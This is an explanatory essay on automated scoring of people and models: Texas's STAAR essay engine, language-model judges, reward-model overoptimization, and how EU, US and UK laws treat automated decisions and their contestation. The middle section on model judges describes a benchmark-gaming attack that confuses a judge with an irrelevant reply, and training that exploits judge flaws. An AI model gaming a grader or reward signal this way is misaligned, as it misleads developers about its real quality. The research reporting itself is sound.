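Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score most written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Developers train the engine, which is not a chatbot, on answers that people have already scored, so that it predicts the score a human would give.

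The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers. The engine alone scored about 72% of them. People scored a random sample of roughly a tenth of the answers, along with unusual answers and those on which the engine was least likely to match an expert. When a person scored an answer, that person's score was final.

About 10% of the essays got an automatic zero that nobody reviewed. Most of these had eight words or fewer, or copied at least 80% of their text from the passage or the question. A person would probably have given most of them a zero too, but the rule also filters out short, sensible answers without anyone reading them.

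For most students, the engine's score determines the result unless someone asks for a review. A low score can put a student in a remedial class or keep her off a sports team. The scores also count toward the A–F ratings Texas gives its schools and, in some places, toward teachers' pay.

#### When a person scores the essay again

In 2025 Dallas ISD sent 5,420 STAAR tests for rescoring by hand, and 35% came back with higher scores (The Dallas Morning News, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). Statewide, scores changed on 28% of about 21,600 tests. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing to passing.

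These figures can't be read as error rates, because districts choose which tests to send and a rescore can raise a result but never lower it. Ordinary disagreement between graders could produce much of the increase. In the state's random sample from 2024, the engine's score for ideas or for conventions (such as grammar and spelling) matched the human score only 49% to 61% of the time, depending on the essay question. If half of the mismatches favour the student, rescoring would raise about 20% to 25% of these scores even for essays picked at random. A statewide rate of 28% therefore doesn't show that the engine was malfunctioning.

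The results for the youngest students are harder to explain this way. About 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted came back with higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Dallas may have sent only the most surprising scores, but a four-point gap is much larger than the usual disagreement.

A Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. That is true of a single essay, since the second reader can be wrong too. But Texas builds the engine to predict human scores and lets a human score override it, so the state's rules make the human score the standard. If the engine consistently scored third graders lower than people did, it would be wrong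 by that standard.

A rescore costs $50 if the result stays the same, and the Dallas principal doubts that many parents at his school would risk the money. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays by students who are one point short of the next performance level, according to *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This is a sensible use of a reader's time, because one more point would change the student's level. It won't help a student whom the engine has underrated by four points, unless her score happens to fall one point short of a level.

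Much simpler software can also deny students credit. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2026 experts reviewed typed answers of a single word or number, which the engine doesn't score, and about 27,200 students gained points. A state official gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The added points raised nine schools' ratings.

#### Writing for the engine

The Texas engine measures features such as spelling, paragraphing, sentence variety and text complexity. A school that depends on its rating has a reason to drill students in these, whether or not their arguments improve. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, showed that an essay can score well without making sense. He built a program that strung together grammatical nonsense, and a commercial essay scorer gave one of its essays 5.4 out of 6.

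Perelman targeted an older product, and few students could produce that kind of nonsense in an exam. Texas also has a partial defence, because it retrains the engine on human scores from each test. If students learn a trick that people see through, the random sample will contain low human scores for essays that use it, and the next version can learn from them. This defence works only if Texas keeps paying people to score essays the engine has already scored. New Jersey has been moving away from having both a person and a machine score each piece of writing, according to Government Technology.

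### Are machines more consistent?

Supporters of machine marking argue that human markers are inconsistent. The eAA, an e-assessment association, points out that markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use double marking and other checks.

The Texas figures partly support this. When two people scored the same essay for ideas or conventions, they gave the same score between 60% and 74% of the time, depending on the question. The engine's models matched a human scorer between 61% and 76% of the time. The engine therefore matches a human scorer about as often as another person does, and its scoring doesn't get harsher over a long day.

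People disagree even more in peer review. Baumann and colleagues note that, in experiments at NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from a different set of reviewers. A defender of AI reviews can fairly ask why they should have to meet a higher standard than human reviews.

Baumann and colleagues reply that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a committee combines their reviews. AI reviewers tend to make the same ones. This can be put more exactly. Suppose each reviewer's score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The error of the average of *n* reviews then has standard deviation

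σ √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

If reviewers' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard error of their average is σ/√*n*, which keeps shrinking as reviewers are added. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error never falls below σ√0.5, the value for two independent reviewers. The average of a thousand AI reviews with that correlation would be slightly less accurate than the average of two independent people who were each as error-prone as one AI.

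Nobody knows the real value of ρ, because papers have no agreed true score to measure errors against. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Some of the agreement between AI reviewers could come from recognising good papers. But their reviews also reused stock phrases, and "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of one model's reviews, whatever the paper was about. Human reviewers share prejudices too, for example in favour of fashionable topics, so their errors aren't fully independent either.

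At ICLR 2026, human scores also predicted the final decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This comparison probably overstates the human advantage. Papers had about four reviews each, most of them human, so the human average usually drew on more reviews. The committee also used those same reviews to decide.

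Consistency is most useful when reviewers broadly agree on what they are looking for and their disagreement is mostly noise, as when they score school essays with a guide. It is less useful when they disagree because they notice different things. Consistency also doesn't make a standard fair. England's 2020 model applied the same formula to every school, and its critics objected to the formula itself.

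### Language models that grade other models

AI developers need to compare versions of a model on thousands of requests that have no single right answer, such as explaining a contract. Paying people to read all the answers is slow and expensive, so developers often give two answers to another language model, called a *judge*, and ask which is better.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons where neither called a tie. The experts agreed with each other on 81%. This result, much the same as the one in Texas, made language models popular as judges.

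But the judges were inconsistent even when comparing the same two answers. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. A company can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. Those judges are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would change its verdict.

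Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), studied a public leaderboard that scores models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed competitor. One model won 23% of its comparisons when told to answer briefly and 64% when told to answer in detail. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

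Judges also tend to favour text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred it. The paper-laundering experiment fits this finding. GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than a Claude reviewer did.

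A developer can exploit such weaknesses without building a useful model. For *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues entered a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. They worded the reply to confuse the judge, and the program achieved a win rate of 86.5% on the leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues had corrected for length.

#### When the grade trains the model

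A developer who reads a judge's grades for a finished model can discount them. A low rank on a public leaderboard is harder to ignore because customers may ask about it. When developers use the judge's grades as the reward in training, each round makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and nobody reviews most of the individual grades. If the judge gives longer answers higher grades, everyone who uses the finished model will get longer answers. As with the hiring tool, the power to shape the model belongs to the people who control the judge, in this case the developers.

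Training also searches for weaknesses in the judge far more thoroughly than any author or student could. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens. They treated one large scoring model as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then selected answers by the imitators' scores. In one method, a language model writes *n* answers to a question and the imitator picks the best. For this method, the true score followed

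*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and it grows with *n*. The constants α and β depend on the imitator. The true score rises until *d* reaches α/(2β) and then falls. At twice that distance the gain is gone, although the imitator's score is still rising.

The "true standard" in this experiment was itself a model, so human judgment might behave differently. Larger imitators trained on more data also held up better, so a good judge can delay the decline. To notice the decline, developers need a measure they haven't trained against, such as people's opinions of a sample of answers. If they test the finished model with the judge that trained it, they will see a rising score and no sign that the answers are getting worse.

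## Where the law draws the line

When a tool scores people rather than other software, the law may give those people rights and place duties on the deployer or the vendor, but usually only if the tool played a large enough part in the decision. Legislators have worded this condition quite differently, and the wording can determine whether the applicant ranked 51st has any rights.

### When a score is the decision

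Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the right covers, which closely matches the 950 rejections in the hiring example.

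Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating a human role, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A harder problem arises when one company produces the score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, a woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

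The German court that first heard her case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU court held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons: treating the score as a "preparatory act" would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22, and an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Unlike the Australian majority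 in *Pintarich*, the court didn't require anyone to have reached a conclusion in their own mind.

"In almost all cases" is an agreement rate, like the 95% for VioGén, so it doesn't prove deference. But this matters less here than in an experiment. If the score is the only reason the bank can give, the applicant needs someone to explain it, even if a careful loan officer would also have refused her.

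The ruling makes a vendor's legal position depend on what its customers do. Suppose SCHUFA sells the same score to two banks. One rejects every applicant who scores below a cut-off. At the other, loan officers read bank statements and often lend to people with low scores. SCHUFA has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's, although its software did the same calculation for both. The court didn't specify how often a customer must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that Article 22 doesn't apply if a person at the bank really makes the decision, but that only appearing to intervene isn't enough.

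National authorities have acted on automated refusals since the ruling. In 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled against a credit agency whose score had led an energy supplier to turn a customer away. The same year, Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records, and the company hadn't properly explained the refusals when the applicants asked. Both cases involved automatic refusals, so neither does much to clarify how the law treats a human reviewer who looks briefly at the software's result and agrees with it.

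#### The contract exception

Even a solely automated rejection can be lawful if it is necessary for entering into a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated first sift could meet this condition when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and may find it impractical to identify suitable candidates without one. The company in the hiring example would struggle to argue this, since one recruiter could read a thousand applications in about a hundred hours.

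The European Commission has proposed relaxing the condition that an automated decision must be necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that an automated decision could then count as necessary even if a person could make the same decision. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in areas such as employment and credit.

In hiring, almost any screening tool would probably meet the condition if it no longer mattered whether a person could do the choosing, because an employer always has to choose among applicants before offering one a contract. Defenders of the change could reply that Article 22 attaches safeguards to this exception, including a right to human intervention, so the applicant would lose less than it seems. How much she would lose depends on how well those safeguards work.

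The change isn't law yet. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on the wider package of amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

### What the tool is for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system mainly by its intended purpose. It lists uses that make a system "high-risk", including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Vendors may sell high-risk systems if the systems meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

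Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to take part, because that doesn't change what the tool is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the class. It can help a vendor's case for an exemption only as evidence that the tool's task is minor.

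The exemption covers four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make. Software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for would qualify, and software that spots incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants could too. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, would not count as performing a narrow procedural task.

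An exempt task can still keep someone from getting a benefit. In the Florida benefits system that Citron described, a relative claiming on a child's behalf couldn't find her status on the menu. If software kept returning her form as incomplete, the task would look procedural, but she still wouldn't get the benefit. The Act may not cover such a system at all, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, the kind that caused much of the harm in Citron's cases.

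Under the draft, a tool that produces a specific recommendation about a case "plays a decisive role" and so can't count as preparatory. This overstates how much such tools influence decisions in practice. The Wisconsin judge often rejected the risk tool's recommendations, and seeing them changed a modest share of the judge's decisions. But vendors have to classify a tool before they sell it, when nobody knows how reviewers will behave. They can at least apply a rule based on the type of output then.

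#### Profiling and split systems

In hiring, the question of material influence will rarely arise, because Article 6(3) never exempts a listed system that performs *profiling*. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as how well they are likely to do a job. A tool that scores applicants does this, so it would stay in the high-risk class even if every recruiter ignored its scores.

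The draft applies this strictly. In one example, a system checks recruitment decisions for departures from company policy. It might otherwise be exempt because it looks for patterns in past decisions, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling and rules out an exemption.

A vendor might try to avoid the high-risk class by selling the hiring tool as separate products. One could convert CVs into a standard format, another compare them with the job description, a third rank them, and a fourth send the letters. The European Commission would treat them as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A component could avoid the high-risk class only if it was genuinely separable and didn't feed into the assessment. The same approach applies to AI agents that divide up a task.

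The draft gives another example, similar to the hiring one, in which a system checks applicants' backgrounds and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. An employer with many applications may drop the high-risk applicants before anyone opens their files. Human review is "formally part of the process", but the draft classifies the system itself as high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances.

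The draft is less careful about how much a tool must influence a decision, using "materially" in one place, "appreciably" in another and "meaningfully" elsewhere. A court might see no difference between these words, but a vendor whose tool is near the threshold will choose the one that suits it. Vendors also make the first assessment themselves. A vendor that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The authorities can later reclassify the system and fine the vendor if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

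The guidelines won't be binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, but national authorities are likely to follow them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November.

The duties for recruitment tools start on 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed them partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on time, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an employer could keep using an old screening tool for years without the duties applying to it.

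### Colorado's "materially influence"

A 2024 Colorado law covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI-generated factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. In May 2026 the legislature replaced this law by votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed the new law on 14 May.

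The new test, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is whether a tool's output "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Deployers must tell people about their use of such a tool, and must describe its role to anyone who gets an adverse outcome.

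In principle, Colorado's test has changed from whether a tool could alter the outcome to whether it actually affects it. A score that the recruiter always ignored might have met the old test because it could have altered the outcome, but it fails the new one because it has no effect.

That is closer to what matters but harder to establish. In the hiring example, the tool was pivotal for only 55 of the 950 dropped applicants. If "affects the outcome" applied to each applicant separately, the company would owe an explanation only to those 55, and it would have to read every file to identify them.

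The test works only if it refers to the tool's effect on the procedure as a whole. The list of ways to affect an outcome supports this reading, since a company can see from its own procedure whether a tool ranks people. The law also lets the attorney general clarify the phrase by adopting "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". An obvious presumption would be that a tool affects the outcome if it removes people whose cases nobody then reviews. But these rules are optional, and the ones he must adopt by 1 January 2027 concern disclosures and people's rights after an adverse outcome.

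#### What Colorado leaves out

Because the definition is so wide, the law excludes fourteen technologies by name, including calculators, spell-checkers and web hosting. It also excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation, so it wouldn't cover the hotel rankings and political feeds discussed earlier.

The exception for advertising contrasts with the AI Act, which lists targeted job advertisements among its high-risk uses. The European Commission says such targeting determines who hears about a vacancy. Someone who never sees the advertisement doesn't apply, so nobody can reject her at a later stage or owe her an explanation. The European rule fits the earlier evidence on rankings better than the exception does on this point.

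Colorado also excludes a tool used only to condense, organize, translate or pass on material for a person reviewing "administrative processing". Suppose a chatbot condenses each of the fifty applications to three lines, and the recruiter reads only those. If the chatbot leaves out the project that would have impressed her, the applicant loses the interview, even though the tool neither scored nor recommended anyone.

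It is unclear whether the exception covers this, because hiring may not count as "administrative processing". A separate exception for summaries applies only if the system produces no inference that materially influences the decision, and choosing what to leave out arguably involves such an inference. A company could still reasonably think it was exempt. The attorney general could make the exception depend on whether the recruiter also opens the files.

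A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. If a recruiter pastes in fifty CVs and asks for the best five, the exemption probably ends, because she intends the chatbot for such a decision. The employer would then owe the applicants notice, while the chatbot's maker could say that it had prohibited this use. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose can also take on the vendor's duties.

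The law addresses the problem of a vendor and an employer blaming each other. In a discrimination case involving a covered tool, a court must divide fault between them according to what each did. A contract can't shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other, except that a vendor has some protection when a customer uses its tool in a way the vendor never intended. Using a tool is also no defence to any other legal duty. McMahon had no such provision to apply but reached much the same conclusion about ChatGPT and the humanities grants.

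### Replacing, assisting and relying

California's privacy regulator adopted a narrower test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision.

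Another Californian agency, the Civil Rights Council, uses a much wider definition in its rules on employment discrimination, which cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates" a human one. If a recruiter studies every file alongside its score, the tool could therefore fall outside the privacy rules but still be covered by the discrimination rules. The two sets of rules don't necessarily contradict each other, because an applicant may need special privacy rights less when a person has really examined her file, but discrimination harms her equally whether or not a person took part.

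In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 redefined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This definition is stricter on companies than a literal reading of "solely", because they can no longer avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer. But the Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify in most cases, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

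New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

Suppose an employer counts a tool's score for 30% of the final mark, references for 35% and an interview for 35%. The tool has less weight than either of the other two, so it may fall outside the law. But if every referee is enthusiastic and interviewers give nearly everyone the same mark, only the tool's score separates the candidates, so it decides who is hired. A criterion's effect on the result depends on how widely its marks vary as well as on its percentage.

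Employers in New York judge for themselves whether their tools meet the definition. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found public audits from only 18. The rest might have been breaking the law, might have had no such tool, or might have concluded that theirs was outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which, so nobody knows how many tools the definition was meant to cover but doesn't.

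A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security's position that its border towers only give alerts bears on whether those safeguards apply. If an alert merely prompts an agent to look at the screen, the department can say that the agent's own observation is the basis for what follows.

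Froude points out that the alerts determine where agents go, which suggests that the department applies the test too late. It considers what the agent relies on when she stops somebody, but not how she came to be looking at that person rather than someone else. A company could similarly argue that its shortlist is no basis for hiring anyone, because the panel relies on the interviews.

### The hiring example under each test

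The table shows how the tests apply to four ways of handling the thousand applications. In the first, the tool rejects 950 applications and nobody reads them. In the second, the recruiter may change any of the thousand recommendations but has time to study only one file in ten. In the third, she studies every file with the score beside it. In the fourth, software lists the applicants alphabetically and she reads every application with equal care.

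The answers cover only whether the test for the tool's role is met. They don't account for where the company is, when each law starts to apply, or exceptions such as consent.

| Test | 950 dropped unread | One file in ten studied | Every file studied beside its score | Alphabetical list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely", with "draws strongly" for a vendor's score | Yes | Probably, for files she doesn't study | Probably not | No |
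| EU AI Act: hiring purpose, no exemption for profiling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the scores affect whom she picks | No |
| California privacy rules: "substantially replace" | Yes | Yes, for files she doesn't study | No | No |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Yes | Probably, for files she doesn't study | No | No |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Yes | Probably | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules her | No |
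| US federal: "principal basis" | Yes | Probably | Depends on how far she relies on the score | No |

All seven tests cover the tool in the first column and exclude the alphabetical list. This is some evidence that legislators agree on the clear cases, even though they disagree about the wording. It also means the company's original procedure is not a borderline case under any of the tests, even if a vendor says that a person makes the final decision.

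The laws differ in the third column. The AI Act covers the tool however diligent the recruiter is, because the tool's purpose is to evaluate applicants. Under the GDPR, the British law and California's privacy rules, her diligence takes the decision out of scope. Colorado's test is whether the scores change whom she picks, and they could do so even if she reads carefully, since applicants near the cut-off are often hard to choose between.

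The British and Californian rules usefully encourage a company that wants to fall outside them to give its recruiter more time to study the files. The AI Act's classification of tools creates no such incentive, but the Act separately requires human oversight. A company may evade the British or Californian rules by pretending that its recruiter studies the files, or it may buy a tool properly classified under the AI Act and neglect the oversight.

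The second column is probably the most common arrangement, and the hardest to judge from outside. The recruiter has studied a hundred files and left nine hundred to the tool, but she has the same formal authority over all of them. A regulator who looks only at her job description would conclude that a human reviewed every decision. To apply the tests correctly, somebody has to find out which files she opened.

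### A nominal human and a trivial tool

A strict test is easy to evade. Suppose the company asks the recruiter to click "confirm" on each of the 950 rejections. At five seconds a click, this takes her 79 minutes, while reading the files would take 95 hours. No decision is then solely automated in the literal sense, but the same applicants are still rejected.

The law has a good answer to this in principle. Under the European guidelines, the British Act and the Californian rules, a review doesn't count if the reviewer signs off without really considering the case. This is hard for a rejected applicant to prove, because the company's log shows 950 human approvals and the applicant can't see how long each one took. A regulator who obtained the log could see this, and five seconds spent on a file that takes six minutes to review would be strong evidence. If the company made the recruiter keep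 each file open for two minutes, the regulator would need better evidence, such as how often the recruiter notices planted errors.

A loose test has the opposite fault of covering too much, because almost any office software contributes something to a decision. A calendar determines which interviewer an applicant meets, and a spell-checker underlines her mistakes, which may put the recruiter off. A law that covered everything that could alter an outcome would cover both. People would get notices with every application and soon stop reading them, including the notice about a tool that had rejected them.

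Colorado's list of exceptions deals with the obvious cases, but vendors can try to fit it by describing a ranking as "search" or a shortlist as a way to "organize" applications. A general principle is better at catching such relabelling, though it leaves honest companies less certain whether the law covers them. Judge Lin applied such a principle in *Mobley* when she distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. Her distinction would exclude the calendar without a specific exception for it.

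The seriousness of each fault depends on what happens once the test is met. Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions. If it applied to every tool that materially influences a decision, the Wisconsin court would need specific legal authority just to show its judge a risk score. A narrow trigger makes sense for a rule that strong, provided institutions can't avoid the rule by adding a nominal reviewer.

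Colorado mainly requires notice, records, an explanation and a chance of review. If it applied those duties only to solely automated decisions, it would miss arrangements like the Polish job centres, where clerks almost never overrode the profile. Sending an unnecessary notice does much less harm than leaving the people affected uninformed. A law can therefore reasonably use a loose test for notice and a stricter one for a ban.

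The AI Act is harder to fit into this scheme because it combines a wide trigger with fairly heavy duties. The main defence is that the vendor bears most of the cost once per product and can spread it over hundreds of customers. That works for a company like Workday, but a small employer that builds its own screening tool has to carry the vendor's duties alone, and may buy from a large vendor instead. The law could so strengthen the concentration that Bommasani and colleagues worried about.

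Someone also has to apply either kind of test. In Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Most companies there will decide for themselves whether their tools materially influence a decision.

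## What people need in order to contest a decision

Even if a law covers the company's screening tool, it does little for the applicant ranked 51st unless she can get someone to review her case. *Contestation* means challenging a decision, or the system behind it, before someone who can change it. A person needs several things to do this, and lacking one may make the others useless.

### Knowing that a tool took part

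In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Students with such posts would lose their visas. *Beyond Transparency*, a political theory paper by Pamuk, cites press reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence. It first justified the revocations with a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check.

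A student who lost her visa couldn't tell whether software had flagged one of her posts, whether an official had read it, or whether her posts had anything to do with the decision. She might spend her time proving she had no criminal record when the real objection was to something she wrote. The scholars who lost their humanities grants had the same problem, and learned that ChatGPT was involved only because a judge made the government produce more documents.

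The law Colorado passed in 2026 requires deployers of covered tools to give notice twice. They must announce beforehand that they use such a tool, which they can do with a prominent link on their website. Within 30 days of a refusal, they must also describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The later notice matters more, because someone who applies for twenty jobs may scroll past twenty links without learning which tool was used to reject her.

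### Finding out what counted

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the EU's Court of Justice, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received also showed that her credit standing was very good. This didn't explain the refusal, and if anything it suggested that the phone company should have accepted her.

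An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK a better explanation or a proper reason for withholding one. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. CK went back to court. An expert there said she would need, among other things, the data about her, the formula, and the value given to each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

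The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The explanation has to help her use her GDPR rights to give her point of view on a solely automated decision and to contest it. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, she must also be able to see how far different data would have changed the outcome.

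Telling a rejected job applicant "you scored 64" would not give her enough information to contest the decision. It would be more useful to tell her that the tool had counted a 14-month gap between jobs, and that she would have made the shortlist with a gap of under six months. She might then reply that the dates are wrong, or that she was on maternity leave.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, so the employer owes an explanation even if a recruiter studied the file. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't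 already provide the explanation. The high-risk duties for recruitment tools start in December 2027, so it may be years before courts settle what "main elements" means.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted much less in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven it in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing report included high risk scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts reoffending. The judge mentioned them among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret.

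The court ruled against Loomis. He could see his scores and check the answers and public records used to produce them, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That assurance is weak evidence, because people often misjudge what influenced them. Loomis also had no way to find out whether the program gave too much weight to a correct answer.

The court barred judges from using the score to make a sentence longer or shorter. It also required warnings that the tool is proprietary, that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and that studies have raised the question of whether it rates Black offenders too high (Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*). *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that such warnings would make judges sceptical, since they leave out how serious the criticisms are. In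 *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to set out their reasoning about the tool on the record. She said the court had asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

### Someone who can answer

Houston's school district could not explain the scores it gave its teachers. From 2011 it rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that compares the progress of a teacher's students with the state average. For several years the result counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals by their progress towards that goal.

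The teachers' union sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), describes a district that paid for scores it could neither calculate nor check. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district didn't audit the scores and admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce them. The union's expert couldn't either, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

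A teacher could have two complaints about her score. SAS might have miscalculated it, for instance by counting another teacher's students as hers. Or the score might be correct by SAS's method and still be a poor measure of her teaching. EVAAS put a teacher in the lowest category if her result was more than two standard errors below average. If the errors follow a bell curve, EVAAS would place about 1 in 44 exactly average teachers there by chance. At her dismissal hearing, a teacher could question the principal about either complaint, but the principal wouldn't know the answer.

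In the federal courts that cover Texas, a public school must tell a teacher why she is being dismissed, in enough detail for her to show any error in the reason. Judge Stephen Smith thought the evidence amply supported the union's claim that the Houston school district had failed to do this. He let that claim go to trial and ruled for the district on the others. A 2017 blog post, *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (value-added model), made the ruling sound more final than it was.

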